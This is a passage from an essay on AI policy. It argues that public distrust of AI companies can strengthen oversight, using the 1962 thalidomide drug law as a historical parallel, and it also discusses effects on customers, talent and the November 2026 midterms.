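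Users could also move to less open developers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order might discourage customers from relying on American AI in the long term. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, was among the models that could find the same flaws, so customers who left Anthropic would have had an alternative. But no published count shows how many left, and those who switched in June may have done so only because they needed a model that was online.

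The little evidence there is on talent is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies drive away good staff by talking about danger. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic was also growing quickly and paid well, so its reputation for safety may explain only part of this, and the figure predates the incidents of 2026.

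The fear that the most open developers lose most is therefore plausible but unproven. It applies mainly to voluntary disclosure. When every developer has to report the same kinds of incident, a company can't look safer than its rivals by keeping quiet.

### How distrust can strengthen oversight

Many people would welcome seeing trust in AI companies fall further. Legislators seldom restrict an industry that voters trust, so distrust may finally make them act.

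American drug law is the best historical example. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, but Richardson-Merrell had given the drug to some 20,000 Americans in supposed trials.

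Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened his bill. *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July, and Congress passed a much stronger law in October. Previously, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA had not objected in time. The new law required companies to wait for approval, prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, and report side effects.

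*Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan and colleagues, found that countries where people trust each other less have more regulation. People in those countries also want more of it, even where they consider the government corrupt. This is evidence against the view that distrust of officials would weaken demand for rules. But the study did not measure whether the regulation protected people, and the paper argues that heavy regulation can in turn keep trust low.

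Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that in the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates' groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and groups campaigning for safety did well. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though any bill would still need Trump's signature. It also found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show that voters rejected AI companies. The law firm WilmerHale notes that candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Laws that answer those complaints may do nothing to help evaluators examine an unreleased model. But they might also go beyond the complaints that prompted them. Thalidomide was a safety disaster, and the law passed in response also required proof that drugs work.

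Distrust has probably also pushed the companies to accept more outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR closer access after a summer of alarming incidents, and said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions. If everyone trusted a developer, it would have less reason to give outsiders access.

This is a strong argument against protecting AI companies' reputations for their own sake, but a weaker defence of attacks on them. Thalidomide harmed babies, so Congress was responding to a real danger. A fabricated incident could also produce a law, but that law would target a danger the forger had invented, and exposure of the forgery would give the industry a strong case for repeal.

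The drug law also depended on people the public trusted. Americans lost confidence in Richardson-Merrell and gave the FDA more power because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had been right about thalidomide. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August 1962. If the company had managed to discredit her in 1961, the drug might have gone on sale in the United States before anyone knew it caused birth defects.
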